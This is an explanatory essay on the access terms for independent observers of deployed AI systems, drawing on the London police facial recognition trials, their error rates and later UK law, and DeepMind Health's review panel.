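# Independent Observers in Live AI Deployments and the Terms of Their Access

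## What do the terms of access for an outside observer decide?

Police forces, hospitals, social media platforms and AI companies sometimes let an outside researcher watch an AI system at work. The researcher may sit in a control room, watch a diagnostic tool being used on a ward, query a platform's logs, or work in an AI company's office to study how its staff use the company's models. An *embedded observer* is a non-employee who works inside the operation while the system is in use or soon afterwards. The *host* is the organisation that runs the system and lets the observer in. The *terms of access* are the conditions that the two sides agree on, or that a law imposes, about scope, dates, data, people, money, confidentiality and publication.

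These terms drew wide attention in September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access much like that of employees. Both companies are *frontier AI companies*, meaning developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Until then, most outside testers had reached such models only through an external interface, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

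### What a live deployment adds

Laboratory testing usually means a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with scored answers. According to *Reality Check* (2025), perhaps the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they leave out how people interpret an AI system's output and act on it. For example, a warning tool can be right nine times in ten and still help nobody if nurses have learned to dismiss its warnings. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes a similar pattern across several fields, where systems with strong scores often fail to be reliably useful in practice.

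Procedures also drift. A rule that a person must review every match may hold in the first week and lapse by the third month, when the queue is longer and the person who wrote the rule has moved on. An observer who sits in on meetings can compare the written process with the real one. Staff at AI companies also keep retraining models and giving them new tools and permissions, so a copy of the setup built for outside testers is soon out of date. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls and norms around a model as on the model itself, for instance on whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs.

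*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) treats effects on people as measurable, but dependent on the user, the context and the course of the interaction. In a *live trial*, a test that takes place during real operations, a wrong result affects a real person. In the London police trials of facial recognition, that could be anyone walking past the camera. A test set doesn't show whether an officer then explains the mistake or stands by it.

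Observing live deployments also has weaknesses. Samples are often small, and nobody can rerun a night shift with the tool switched off. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff who know a researcher is present may censor themselves or move sensitive talk to channels the researcher cannot see. Laboratory tests are still better for comparing the error rates of two models.

### Who else examines these systems

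The word "evaluator" covers people in very different positions. An internal evaluator works for the host, can see nearly everything, and can talk directly to the engineer who built the system. But the host assigns the work, pays the salary and decides what information is released. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, described the result in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

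The host hires a contracted auditor from outside, usually to check a defined claim against a defined standard. Financial audit has long had rules to keep this relationship honest, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes applying several of them to AI: public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods before an auditor joins a company they examined, and limits on selling that company other services. Without such rules, an external auditor may not be independent of the host. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early AI audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope, and in some cases may have been able to block negative results.

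A regulator's inspector can insist on access that other visitors have to request. US meat plants cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is there. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a federal bank supervisor keeps staff permanently inside the largest banks. Charnock and colleagues offer these as models for AI. However, the agency rather than the inspector generally decides what the public gets to read.

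At the far end, researchers study a system from outside, through the public product, a paid interface or public records. The host never sees their drafts, but they have roughly the same view of the system as any customer. The host can also close their accounts or sue them, so some scholars have proposed "safe harbour" agreements that protect good-faith testing.

An embedded observer gets something close to an internal evaluator's view without being an employee. Unless a law guarantees this access, it depends on the company's permission. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that independent evaluation of frontier AI currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Depending on the terms, an embedded observer can be nearly as free as an outside researcher or nearly as constrained as an employee.

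### The terms and what each one settles

Hosts have begun to publish their own lists of access terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, has headings for scoping, the on-site environment, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Any agreement has to settle eight questions, whether or not it states them.

**When does observation start?** An observer who arrives after a hospital has switched on a tool cannot see how the ward worked without it. At AI companies, outside testing traditionally took place just before public release. By then *internal deployment*, the company's use of its own models for its own work, may have been running for months. Advance notice gives the host time to tidy documents and prepare staff, so inspectors in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards sometimes come unannounced. Hosts that decide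 case by case whether to invite observers may invite them mainly when they expect a good result.

The terms of access decide which questions are in scope. An observer whom the host admits to measure accuracy may have no standing to report on understaffing, even if understaffing explains the errors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI named four areas it wants outside assessors to examine. The list may well be a good one, but the host wrote it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would build assessments around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. This gives everyone a clear target but leaves a gap wherever the developer has made no claim, unless the observer may widen the scope during the assessment.

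The terms of access decide who selects the data, which affects what an observer can conclude from it. If a platform's staff pick 10,000 posts to hand over, the observer can describe little beyond those posts. If the observer draws them at random from the full log, they can estimate a rate for the whole platform. The terms also decide who rules on requests made midway. Under those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. The observer still won't have the declined data, but readers will know what is missing.

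**Who may be interviewed, and who else is in the room?** Employees tend to say more in an informal conversation than in a documented one, including things they have not told their managers. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, therefore asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Hosts worry that confidential information will get out, and AI companies are discussing having employees watch the embedded teams as they work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). That would protect secrets, but I expect the conversations would lose most of their candour.

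**Who pays?** The Forum's letter rules out any payment that depends on the findings. Some observers go further and take no fee, although free resources are harder to avoid. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's standards cannot deal with a nonfinancial incentive, the hope of future access, which may lead an evaluator to go easy on a host in order to be invited back.

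The terms of access decide what stays confidential, through non-disclosure agreements, company laptops and limits on taking notes home. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, work in lockable rooms with read-only access to the inspected bank's systems. Observers also take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and restricts the most sensitive, such as which developer's unreleased model it is testing, to the researchers directly involved. The terms themselves may also be secret, in which case readers cannot tell whether the observer never asked a question or the host did not allow it.

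**The terms decide who sees a draft report, and when.** A host that sees the draft early can catch errors and close a security hole before attackers read about it. OpenAI's principles, as Constantin reports them, give companies time to fix problems before the findings are published. The public may therefore first hear of a fault after it has been fixed, so the report needs to include how long the fault lasted.

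**What happens if the host withdraws?** Some agreements let the host withdraw partway through. A withdrawal that the public never learns about is a *silent exit*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR offered this option partly because it needs good working relationships with companies. The option probably brings in hosts who would otherwise refuse, but a reader who sees four published assessments cannot know whether four or six were started. Charnock and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which the host can block publication of the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the visit.

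### The ladder of control over publication

The table below uses an invented case to compare four levels of control a host can have over an observer's text. The observer spends a month of nights on a hospital ward that uses an AI tool to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The first row shows two sentences from the observer's draft, unchanged.

| Host's power | What the hospital can do | What the public reads |
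|---|---|---|
| No review | Nothing before publication | "Nurses dismissed 62 of 100 night-time alerts without opening the patient's record. Two of these patients later needed intensive care." |
| Right of reply | Correct facts and respond, without power to change the text | "Nurses dismissed 58 of 96 night-time alerts without opening the patient's record. Two of these patients later needed intensive care. The hospital replies that nurses had often just checked the patient at the bedside." |
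| Redaction right | Remove specified non-public information | "Nurses dismissed (removed) night-time alerts without opening the patient's record. (Removed.)" |
| Publication veto | Stop the report from appearing | Nothing, or a line saying that an assessment took place |

The second version is best for the reader. The hospital noticed that four of the alerts came from a training account, the observer checked the log, and both figures changed. The reply about bedside checks doesn't refute the finding, but it offers an explanation that someone could test. UMass Chan Medical School uses a similar procedure when it assesses AI systems. The applicant may check the facts about the system and the workflow in a draft, but the assessors keep control of the clinical ratings.

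Redaction is harder to judge, because the reader sees the same blank whether the reason for a cut was good or weak. The hospital had a decent reason to cut the second sentence, since two intensive-care patients from one ward in one month may be easy to identify, but a much weaker reason to cut the count.

How much a host can redact depends partly on the permitted grounds. The AI Evaluator Forum would limit removals to intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety, and would put a time limit on the process. Some agreements instead let the host redact non-public information in general. Since almost everything an embedded observer learns is non-public, that power could come close to a veto.

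The terms also decide what the observer may say about the gaps. In a *redaction summary statement*, the observer tells readers whether the removed material mattered to the conclusions. On the sepsis ward, a sentence saying that the missing count was central would give readers much of the warning, though none of the evidence. Such statements have limits. METR calls its own decisions about relevance subjective and says that some supporting detail was removed from its report without any specific note.

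### Why hosts admit observers, and why they hesitate

Hosts also benefit from outside observers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists confirmation of safety claims, independence of method and extra expertise among the benefits of outside assessment. OpenAI says outside assessors protect against self-confirmation, the habit of finding what one already believes. An observer may also spot a fault before it causes an incident, which is better for everyone.

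There are also real reasons for caution, some of which are duties to other people. A hospital must keep patient information confidential even if a researcher wants to publish it, and a detailed account of how an AI company confines its agents could help an attacker. Protecting commercial secrets is more self-interested, but a company that expects to lose them will not grant access. An observer's notes could also create legal exposure. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an observer's notes. Charnock and colleagues add that, while participation is voluntary, only the companies that volunteer bear these risks.

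The public, on the other hand, has an interest in findings that the host has not selected. People whom a system flags, treats or ranks seldom chose it and cannot inspect it themselves. Perhaps the clearest statement of the problem comes from a host. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says of Anthropic's own safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes the line as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

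What AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions, a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. Careful drafting can narrow the overlap but is unlikely to remove it, so it matters a good deal who rules on a disputed passage. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, a dispute goes first to a contact person at the company, then to its executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

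## What happened when researchers observed police facial recognition trials?

London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition on the public ten times between August 2016 and February 2019, in what it called trials. The technology compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a *watchlist*, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for, and alerts officers to likely matches. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six deployments, which began in June 2018. Pete Fussey, a sociologist, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, both worked at the University of Essex. The Register (2019) called their access "unprecedented".

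Officers fixed cameras to poles or to a police van. Software scored each passing face from zero to one for similarity to the watchlist photographs, and a score of 0.55 or more produced an alert in a control room. Officers there compared the two pictures and decided whether the match was credible, a step that Fussey and Murray call adjudication. If they thought it was, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and checked their identity.

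### What the police let the observers see

Fussey attended all six deployments from start to finish. He spent most of his time in the control room, watching officers judge alerts, and also talked to the teams making the stops. He sat in on the briefing before and the debriefing after each deployment. The police invited the researchers to several planning meetings and gave them internal documents, including the force's legal case for the trials. The police never refused a request to speak to anyone in the force. Because most of the deployments were weeks or months apart, the researchers could go back to officers with follow-up questions.

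The study covered human rights compliance, governance and how officers used the system, while a separate police team measured technical performance. The two teams talked before publication to settle matters of fact, and Fussey and Murray adopted the police's method of counting alerts, which probably prevented a dispute over how many there had been. Each side remained free to interpret the numbers, and their interpretations were very different.

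The researchers sent the police a draft and offered them a right of reply. The police read it and chose not to respond. Tony Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the force publicly criticised the findings after publication. If the force had replied to the draft, readers could have weighed its objections alongside the evidence, and there might have been less confusion about error rates.

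Nothing in the researchers' account of the terms suggests that the Metropolitan Police could cut or block their text, and they thank the force for respecting their independence. The force also gave access to people it had no agreement with. At least twice, politicians who opposed the technology turned up unannounced and asked to see the control room. Senior officers discussed the security risk and let them in.

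### Who paid for the study

According to Fussey and Murray, the Economic and Social Research Council, a public body that funds academic research, paid for the Essex study through a larger project on human rights and technology. The Met hosted the study and paid for the deployments, but did not fund the research. Several accounts from July 2019, including Thompson's, wrongly say the Met commissioned the study. Davies (2019) makes this mistake in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, for ABC News, as does the campaign group Big Brother Watch in its post *Sky News & others* (2019). The confusion is understandable, because the force's own planning documents called for an external evaluation as well as an internal one, and the force supported the research once it began.

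The word "commissioned" better fits the evaluation of Britain's other major public trials of live facial recognition, which South Wales Police ran from May 2017 to March 2018. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, provided most of the money on condition that the force commission an independent evaluation. Bethan Davies, Martin Innes and Andrew Dawson of Cardiff University carried it out and published their report in 2018. Computer Weekly was therefore wrong to call the Essex report the first independent one on a UK force's use of the technology. The Guardian also overlooked the Cardiff report when it later called the Essex report the only independent academic review.

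The two teams used similar methods, including watching officers at work, and Fussey and Murray call the Cardiff evaluation the study most like their own. Both teams also saw some of the same problems, such as the difficulty of singling out one person by clothing. Welsh officers struggled to describe one person in a crowd of rugby fans in red jerseys, and a London team looked for a woman in a black coat with a fur hood on the coldest day of the winter. The Cardiff researchers found that officers got better at using the system with experience.

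The trials differed in who decided there should be an observer. In Wales, an outside funder made evaluation a condition of releasing its grant to South Wales Police. The Met paid for its own trials and faced no such condition, and it had already run four deployments when the Essex research started. However, such a condition leaves the police to commission their own evaluator, whereas the Essex team brought its own funding. The best arrangement would probably be a funder that requires an evaluation and pays for it separately.

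### What the late start cost

Fussey and Murray say that because they arrived late, they could not examine in detail the Met's original decision to hold trials, its choice of how to run them, or the legal thinking at that stage.

The Metropolitan Police could have begun with volunteers on the watchlist, as the German authorities did in Berlin, or tested the software on a live crowd without stopping anyone, as US government evaluators had done. The Met produced no document explaining why it chose live policing operations from the outset. Its staff later told the researchers that a volunteers-only trial, held in April 2019 after the public deployments had ended, taught them little of use for real policing. That may well be true, but it does not show whether anyone considered the alternatives in 2016.

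The dates of the documents raise a similar problem. The earliest legal mandate the researchers obtained is dated 23 July 2018, after five of the ten deployments. They could not establish whether it replaced an earlier version. If it did not, they argue, the police would have had no way of ensuring that the first deployments were lawful. An observer in the 2016 planning meetings could have asked to see the legal advice.

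Most of the alerts also occurred before the observers arrived. Of the 150 alerts across the ten deployments, 104 came from the first four, for which the researchers had only police counts. The Notting Hill Carnival in 2017 accounted for 96 of these. The software had since changed, so the carnival figures would be little help in assessing the later system, but they might have been very useful for understanding how officers first learned to respond to the technology.

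Fussey and Murray were able to examine the Met's written plan for evaluating the trials. It explained how to measure the software's performance. They found no comparable plan for judging whether the software was useful to the police, although judging this was one of the trials' stated purposes.

### Forty-two alerts

The system produced 46 alerts during the six observed deployments. The researchers set aside three that came before the street teams were in place and one that repeated an earlier match of the same man, which left 42.

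Officers judged 16 of the 42 alerts not credible and took no action on them. They tried to stop the other 26 people and lost four of them, usually in the crowd. They checked the identity of the remaining 22, of whom eight were the person on the watchlist and 14 were somebody else. The table sorts the alerts by deployment, using the researchers' record of each one.

| Deployment | Alerts counted | Officers rejected the match | Officers lost the person | Check found the right person | Check found the wrong person |
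|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **42** | **16** | **4** | **8** | **14** |

The eight confirmed matches were 19% of all 42 alerts and 36% of the 22 completed checks. Both percentages are based on very few cases. If each check is treated as an independent draw, eight matches in 22 checks is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 57%.

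Results also differed between deployments. At Stratford, officers believed every alert, and all of them were wrong. In Soho and Romford, they rejected 16 alerts, and eight of the 17 people they stopped and checked had been correctly matched. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the watchlists also grew from a few hundred people to around 2,000, and the police installed better cameras before Romford, so there is no single clear cause.

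Correct matches were not always useful. In Romford, the system correctly recognised a man who was still on the outdated watchlist although the courts had already dealt with his case, and the police let him go. A person matched in Soho said the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist, but officers arrested them for a different, lesser offence that would probably not have justified a place on the list. In total, the eight correct matches led to seven arrests.

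The records also allow a rough test of a stricter match threshold. In Soho and Romford, where Fussey and Murray list the similarity scores, all nine people whom the police stopped by mistake had scored 0.60 or less, and six of the eight correct matches had scored 0.61 or more. A threshold of 0.61 would thus have removed all nine mistaken alerts, along with two correct ones. The numbers are tiny, and a good threshold is easy to pick after seeing the results. Still, the accuracy of a system like this depends heavily on a setting that the police can change.

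### How one trial produced several error rates

The Met put the system's error rate at 0.1%, while newspapers reported that it was 81% inaccurate. The Met divided incorrect matches by the number of people whose faces the cameras had scanned, according to the privacy advocate Paul Bischoff, quoted in Verdict. Dividing incorrect matches by the number of alerts gives the 81% figure.

The same system can have a low error rate per face and still be wrong in most of its alerts. In a hypothetical crowd of 30,000 people, ten are on the watchlist. The software spots eight of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, or about 30 people. The error rate per face is 0.1%, but 30 of the 38 alerts are wrong, which is about 79%. False alerts outnumber correct ones because so few people in the crowd are on the watchlist.

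The London figures can be calculated in at least five ways, and each answers a different question.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts divided by all faces scanned | 0.1%, according to the police | A passer-by's chance of setting off a false alert |
| 34 unconfirmed alerts out of 42 | 81% | How often an alert did not lead to a confirmed match |
| 14 wrong people out of 22 checked | 64% | How often the police stopped and checked the wrong person |
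| 14 wrong people out of 42 alerts | 33% | How often an alert led to a mistaken stop |
| 16 rejected alerts out of 42 | 38% | How often officers disbelieved the software |

The 81% covers the 14 people whom the police stopped by mistake, the four they lost, and the 16 they never tried to stop. Thompson's article takes the figure to mean that officers wrongly stopped everyone the software had misidentified, but they stopped only 14 of the 34. Davies reported that 81% of those flagged were innocent, which also goes further than the evidence. Fussey and Murray describe the other eight matches as "verifiably correct" and add that nobody can know whether the software was right about a person whose identity nobody checked. Most of the 16 rejected alerts were surely mistakes, since officers noticed that some involved a person of the wrong sex or ethnicity, but Fussey and Murray chose not to assume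 that the others were mistakes too.

The 38% follows the Cardiff team's definition, which counts an alert as false if the officer looking at it rejects it. This is convenient for evaluators because every alert gets a verdict without anyone leaving the control room. In London, the definition would have counted as true all 26 alerts that officers accepted, yet identity checks proved at least 14 of them wrong.

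The police figure, a rate per face scanned, is a reasonable measure of how much risk the cameras pose to an ordinary pedestrian, but it is less useful for judging the stops. During the second Stratford deployment, the cameras ran for ten hours and produced one alert, and officers stopped the wrong person. The error rate per face scanned was extremely low that day, even though the only alert was wrong. A force that publishes only this rate leaves out how likely an alert is to be right, which is what an officer most needs to know when one appears.

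None of these rates includes the wanted people who walked past unnoticed. To count them, testers need to know who is in the crowd. The Met kept a separate "blue" watchlist of police officers and technical staff for this kind of test, and its own team analysed the results.

### What happened in the control room

Accuracy figures would not capture much of what Fussey saw. The official instructions were sound, and every briefing stressed that an alert alone did not establish anyone's identity. But at a briefing in June 2018, one officer told colleagues that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". No officer rejected an alert until midway through the third observed deployment.

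Officers sometimes radioed a description to the street team while they were still discussing whether the match was credible. They did this because a person can vanish within seconds, but every time, the street team tried to stop the person. Fussey and Murray call the resulting habit a "presumption to intervene". When the officers in the van disagreed during the last deployment, they went ahead with the stop.

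The handheld devices carried by street teams in Romford made this worse. They received alerts at the same time as the control room and were meant to add a second check, so that an officer could look at both pictures before approaching anyone. But the street teams frequently overruled decisions not to stop someone and never overruled a decision to make a stop. On at least five occasions during the last deployment, officers with the devices made the decisive choice, and they were right twice and wrong three times. The devices also showed possible matches below the 0.55 threshold, which the control room did not see.

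One of the three mistakes involved a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed that he was not the person on the watchlist. Meanwhile, staff in the control room were concluding that the match was not credible. One of the researchers watched the stop up close and later reviewed video of it. The boy is one of the five wrong people in the last row of the table above.

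Police also arrested or fined people who had not set off an alert. They made eight arrests during the first Romford deployment, and only two followed from a camera match. Three of the other six people were arrested for drug offences after avoiding the cameras. Another man covered his face, argued with the officers who stopped him and received a £90 fine. The police say he became abusive, and campaigners who were there say officers goaded him. The deployment ended early that afternoon because too many officers were busy with arrests.

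Fussey and Murray use these episodes to make a general point about trials. People can refuse to take part in a research study without having it held against them, but a police officer may see someone who avoids a camera as suspicious. The Met ran an experiment and a police operation at the same time, so it treated people as both research subjects and potential suspects, and it put policing first when the two conflicted.

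Access was needed mainly for this material. The report's best-known conclusion, that a court might well find the trials unlawful, rested largely on case law and on documents such as the legal mandate and the data protection assessment. To its credit, the Met had put both on its website, though the law did not require it to publish the assessment. A lawyer with no access to the trials could have written much of that analysis, but nobody outside the van could have known that officers on the street were overruling decisions made inside it.

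### The Bridges judgment and a new test

A court case over the Welsh trials was already under way while the Essex report was being written. According to a chapter published by the AI Now Institute (2023), the claimant, Ed Bridges, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face at a peaceful protest against the arms trade and again while he was Christmas shopping. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. The judges held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. They also held that its data protection assessment was flawed and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. They rejected the argument that the interference with Bridges's privacy was disproportionate.

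The judgment concerned a different force, so it did not directly confirm Fussey and Murray's prediction about the Met. But the court's reasoning was close to theirs, as they had also criticised vague watchlist criteria and the lack of clear public rules.

*MPS called up on false claim of LFR support* (Thompson, 2020) reported that in February 2020 the government's Biometrics Commissioner, Paul Wiles, complained that the Met had wrongly claimed his support for live facial recognition in an official assessment. Wiles's view was that Parliament should decide. During the trials, the Met's website had also named the commissioner among the authorities that regulated its use of the technology, but his office told the Essex researchers that this was not part of his legal role. An outsider's name can lend a deployment credibility even when the outsider has not endorsed it, so observers have good reason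 to keep control over how hosts describe the observers' work.

The Court of Appeal's point about bias required a different kind of evidence. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, published a test of the software used by the Met and South Wales Police. The Met commissioned the test, according to Biometric Update. About 400 volunteers walked past the cameras, and the testers loaded 178,000 images into the system, according to Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*, a digest of a Guardian article. The testers knew who the volunteers were, so they could check whether an alert was right without a police officer stopping anyone. The Minderoo Centre, a research centre at Cambridge University, said the results showed a substantial improvement in accuracy, but that work remained to make police use fair,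 transparent and accountable.

In August 2025 Fussey and the Met disagreed in public about what this study shows. The Met said that it had reformed its practice after the test and that the system was now effectively free of bias. Fussey told The Guardian that the Met's claims were "not substantiated by the facts in that report". He pointed out that the police can adjust the system's sensitivity. A more sensitive setting finds more wanted people but carries a greater risk of bias by race, sex and age. At a threshold of 0.6, the system wrongly flagged seven people in the test, all from ethnic minorities.

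The dispute is largely about sample size. Seven false alerts is a small sample, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. If half of the people who might have set off a false alert had been white, none of the seven would be white by chance in only about one in 128 tests. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alerts, which is good for the public but leaves less evidence about whom the remaining errors affect. If 100 volunteers from one ethnic group walk past and the system wrongly flags none of them, the true rate for that group could still be as high as 3%. A test can therefore show that a system rarely makes mistakes without showing that those mistakes affect all groups equally. The Met had good grounds to say that its software was much better than in 2019, but a few hundred volunteers are probably too few to support the stronger claim that it was "free of bias".

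Data from live use have not settled whether the system is biased. Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2025), a response to the Met's annual report on the technology, says that 80% of the people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met has put the number of false alerts at 12 in a year, so even if the two periods do not match exactly, the percentage describes only about ten people. That is too few for firm conclusions, but it does not show that the system is unbiased either.

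### Police evaluation and the law in 2026

The legal position has shifted in favour of the police. In August 2025 Great Britain's equality regulator called the Met's plans to expand its use of the technology unlawful (Syal, 2025, *Met's facial recognition plan unlawful, claims watchdog*). In April 2026 the High Court disagreed, rejecting a case brought by Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom police detained in 2024 after the system misidentified him, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. According to Biometric Update, the judges wrote that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination.

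That remark is easy to misread as a finding that there is no bias. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks*, point out that the judges dealt only with the legal questions Thompson had put to them. A court decides the case the parties bring, on the evidence they supply, whereas an observer can follow up a problem nobody thought of at the start. Fussey and Murray deliberately left room in their methods for this.

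After the ruling, the Metropolitan Police said that its cameras had scanned more than three million faces in the previous year, with 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. That is one false alert per 250,000 faces, compared with one per 1,000 at the 0.1% rate of 2019. Both rates are shares of all faces scanned, and they are comparable only if the force still counts false alerts in the same way, particularly those that officers reject without checking anyone's identity. The improvement still looks real when false alerts are compared with all alerts. False alerts were probably the majority in Romford, but 12 in a year can hardly be, since the force reports more than 2,100 arrests from the technology in total.

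Essex Police, which has no connection with the university study, paused its use of live facial recognition after academics found that its cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. Wilding and Booth reported the decision in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, after the data protection regulator disclosed it. At least 13 forces had used the technology by then. The Scottish government has been more cautious and wants to make sure that police use is lawful before any deployment begins, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

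The Met has moved from vans to cameras on lampposts and similar structures, which it piloted in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, roughly one for every 2,700 people. The force plans to install such cameras in the West End by the end of the year. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the Met recorded 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier. Without a similar area for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused. Neither account gives the number of alerts or mistaken stops, so readers cannot calculate the rates for Croydon that Fussey and Murray published for Stratford, Soho and Romford.

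On 4 November 2026, after a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026, the government announced plans for a law specifically on facial recognition and similar technologies. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), it promises an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, the body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. Police will be allowed to use facial recognition only where they have reason to think that wanted people may be present, and independent testers will have to check the software for bias by age, sex and race.

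These plans address several of the criticisms from 2019, above all the lack of an explicit legal basis. But independent software testing would not have revealed most of what Fussey saw in the van, where the main problem was how officers responded to alerts. The Home Office announcement does not mention outside researchers in control rooms. The new body could send its own inspectors if Parliament gives it the necessary powers and budget.

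William Webster, the current commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, has raised the same uncertainty. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomes the plans but asks what oversight will look like in practice, whether the new body will have enough resources, and who will decide whether a given use of the technology works. Webster has watched recent deployments in person and reports that practice differs between police forces. As of mid-November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

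On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened its own inquiry into whether new police technologies are delivering the benefits that forces expected (*New inquiry*, 2026). In 2016 the Met set out to answer that question for live facial recognition, but Fussey and Murray could find no plan for doing so.

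## How do outside evaluators study clinical AI in use?

Hospitals record most of what happens to their patients, so an evaluator with access to those records can often compare an AI tool's warning with what later happened to the patient. The Metropolitan Police could make a similar comparison only when officers managed to stop someone. Hospitals and vendors differ in whom they allow to see the records and on what terms.

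The table compares four cases. DeepMind, an AI company, appointed a review panel for its health unit. An anthropologist studied a sepsis tool at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. University of Michigan researchers tested a sepsis model sold by Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records. OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, studied a tool they had developed together.

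| Case | Who let the evaluators in | Who held the data | Who paid | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health, 2016 to 2018 | The company | The company, on behalf of a hospital | The company | The panel, without the company's approval |
| Sepsis Watch at Duke | The team building the tool | The hospital | Foundations paid for the anthropologist's work, and Duke paid for the tool | The anthropologist, sometimes jointly with the developers |
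| Epic's sepsis model at Michigan | The hospital, with no invitation from Epic | The hospital | The university employed the researchers | The researchers |
| AI Consult at Penda Health | Penda and OpenAI, which studied their own tool | Penda | The two companies, whose staff ran the study | The two companies |

### DeepMind's review panel

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, founded DeepMind Health in February 2016 and announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers at the same time. The unit's main product was Streams, a mobile app that showed doctors and nurses alerts for acute kidney injury, which is sudden kidney damage with few early symptoms. The alerts came from a standard NHS England algorithm. Streams used no machine learning, so the panel spent much of its time on a rule-based alert. The unit's machine-learning work, on eye scans and radiotherapy planning, was still at the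 research stage.

Few outside reviewers of a technology company have had freer terms than the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel. According to the panel (2017), its members signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press whenever they wished. They chose their own topics and hired experts without asking the company, and their only fixed duty was to produce an annual report. DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000 and agreed to raise it when they needed more, and they spent £59,315.

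DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers were unpaid, to mark their independence, but Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had personally chosen all of them. In an essay that the panel printed in its first report, he wrote that he wanted people who could be angry and critical, and that the company's lawyers had taken some convincing to drop the usual secrecy agreements. Suleyman and King (2017) say in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that he wrote the essay before reading the rest of the report.

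The budget mattered because the reviewers could not assess the technology themselves. They hired a security firm, First Base Technologies, which spent two weeks testing the app and the systems behind it, and visited the data centre. The firm found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium. The reviewers asked the medical royal colleges to suggest specialists who could judge each project's clinical value. They also commissioned an ergonomics consultancy, which noticed that staff could not use the touchscreen while wearing surgical gloves and recommended a better way of handling large numbers of alerts.

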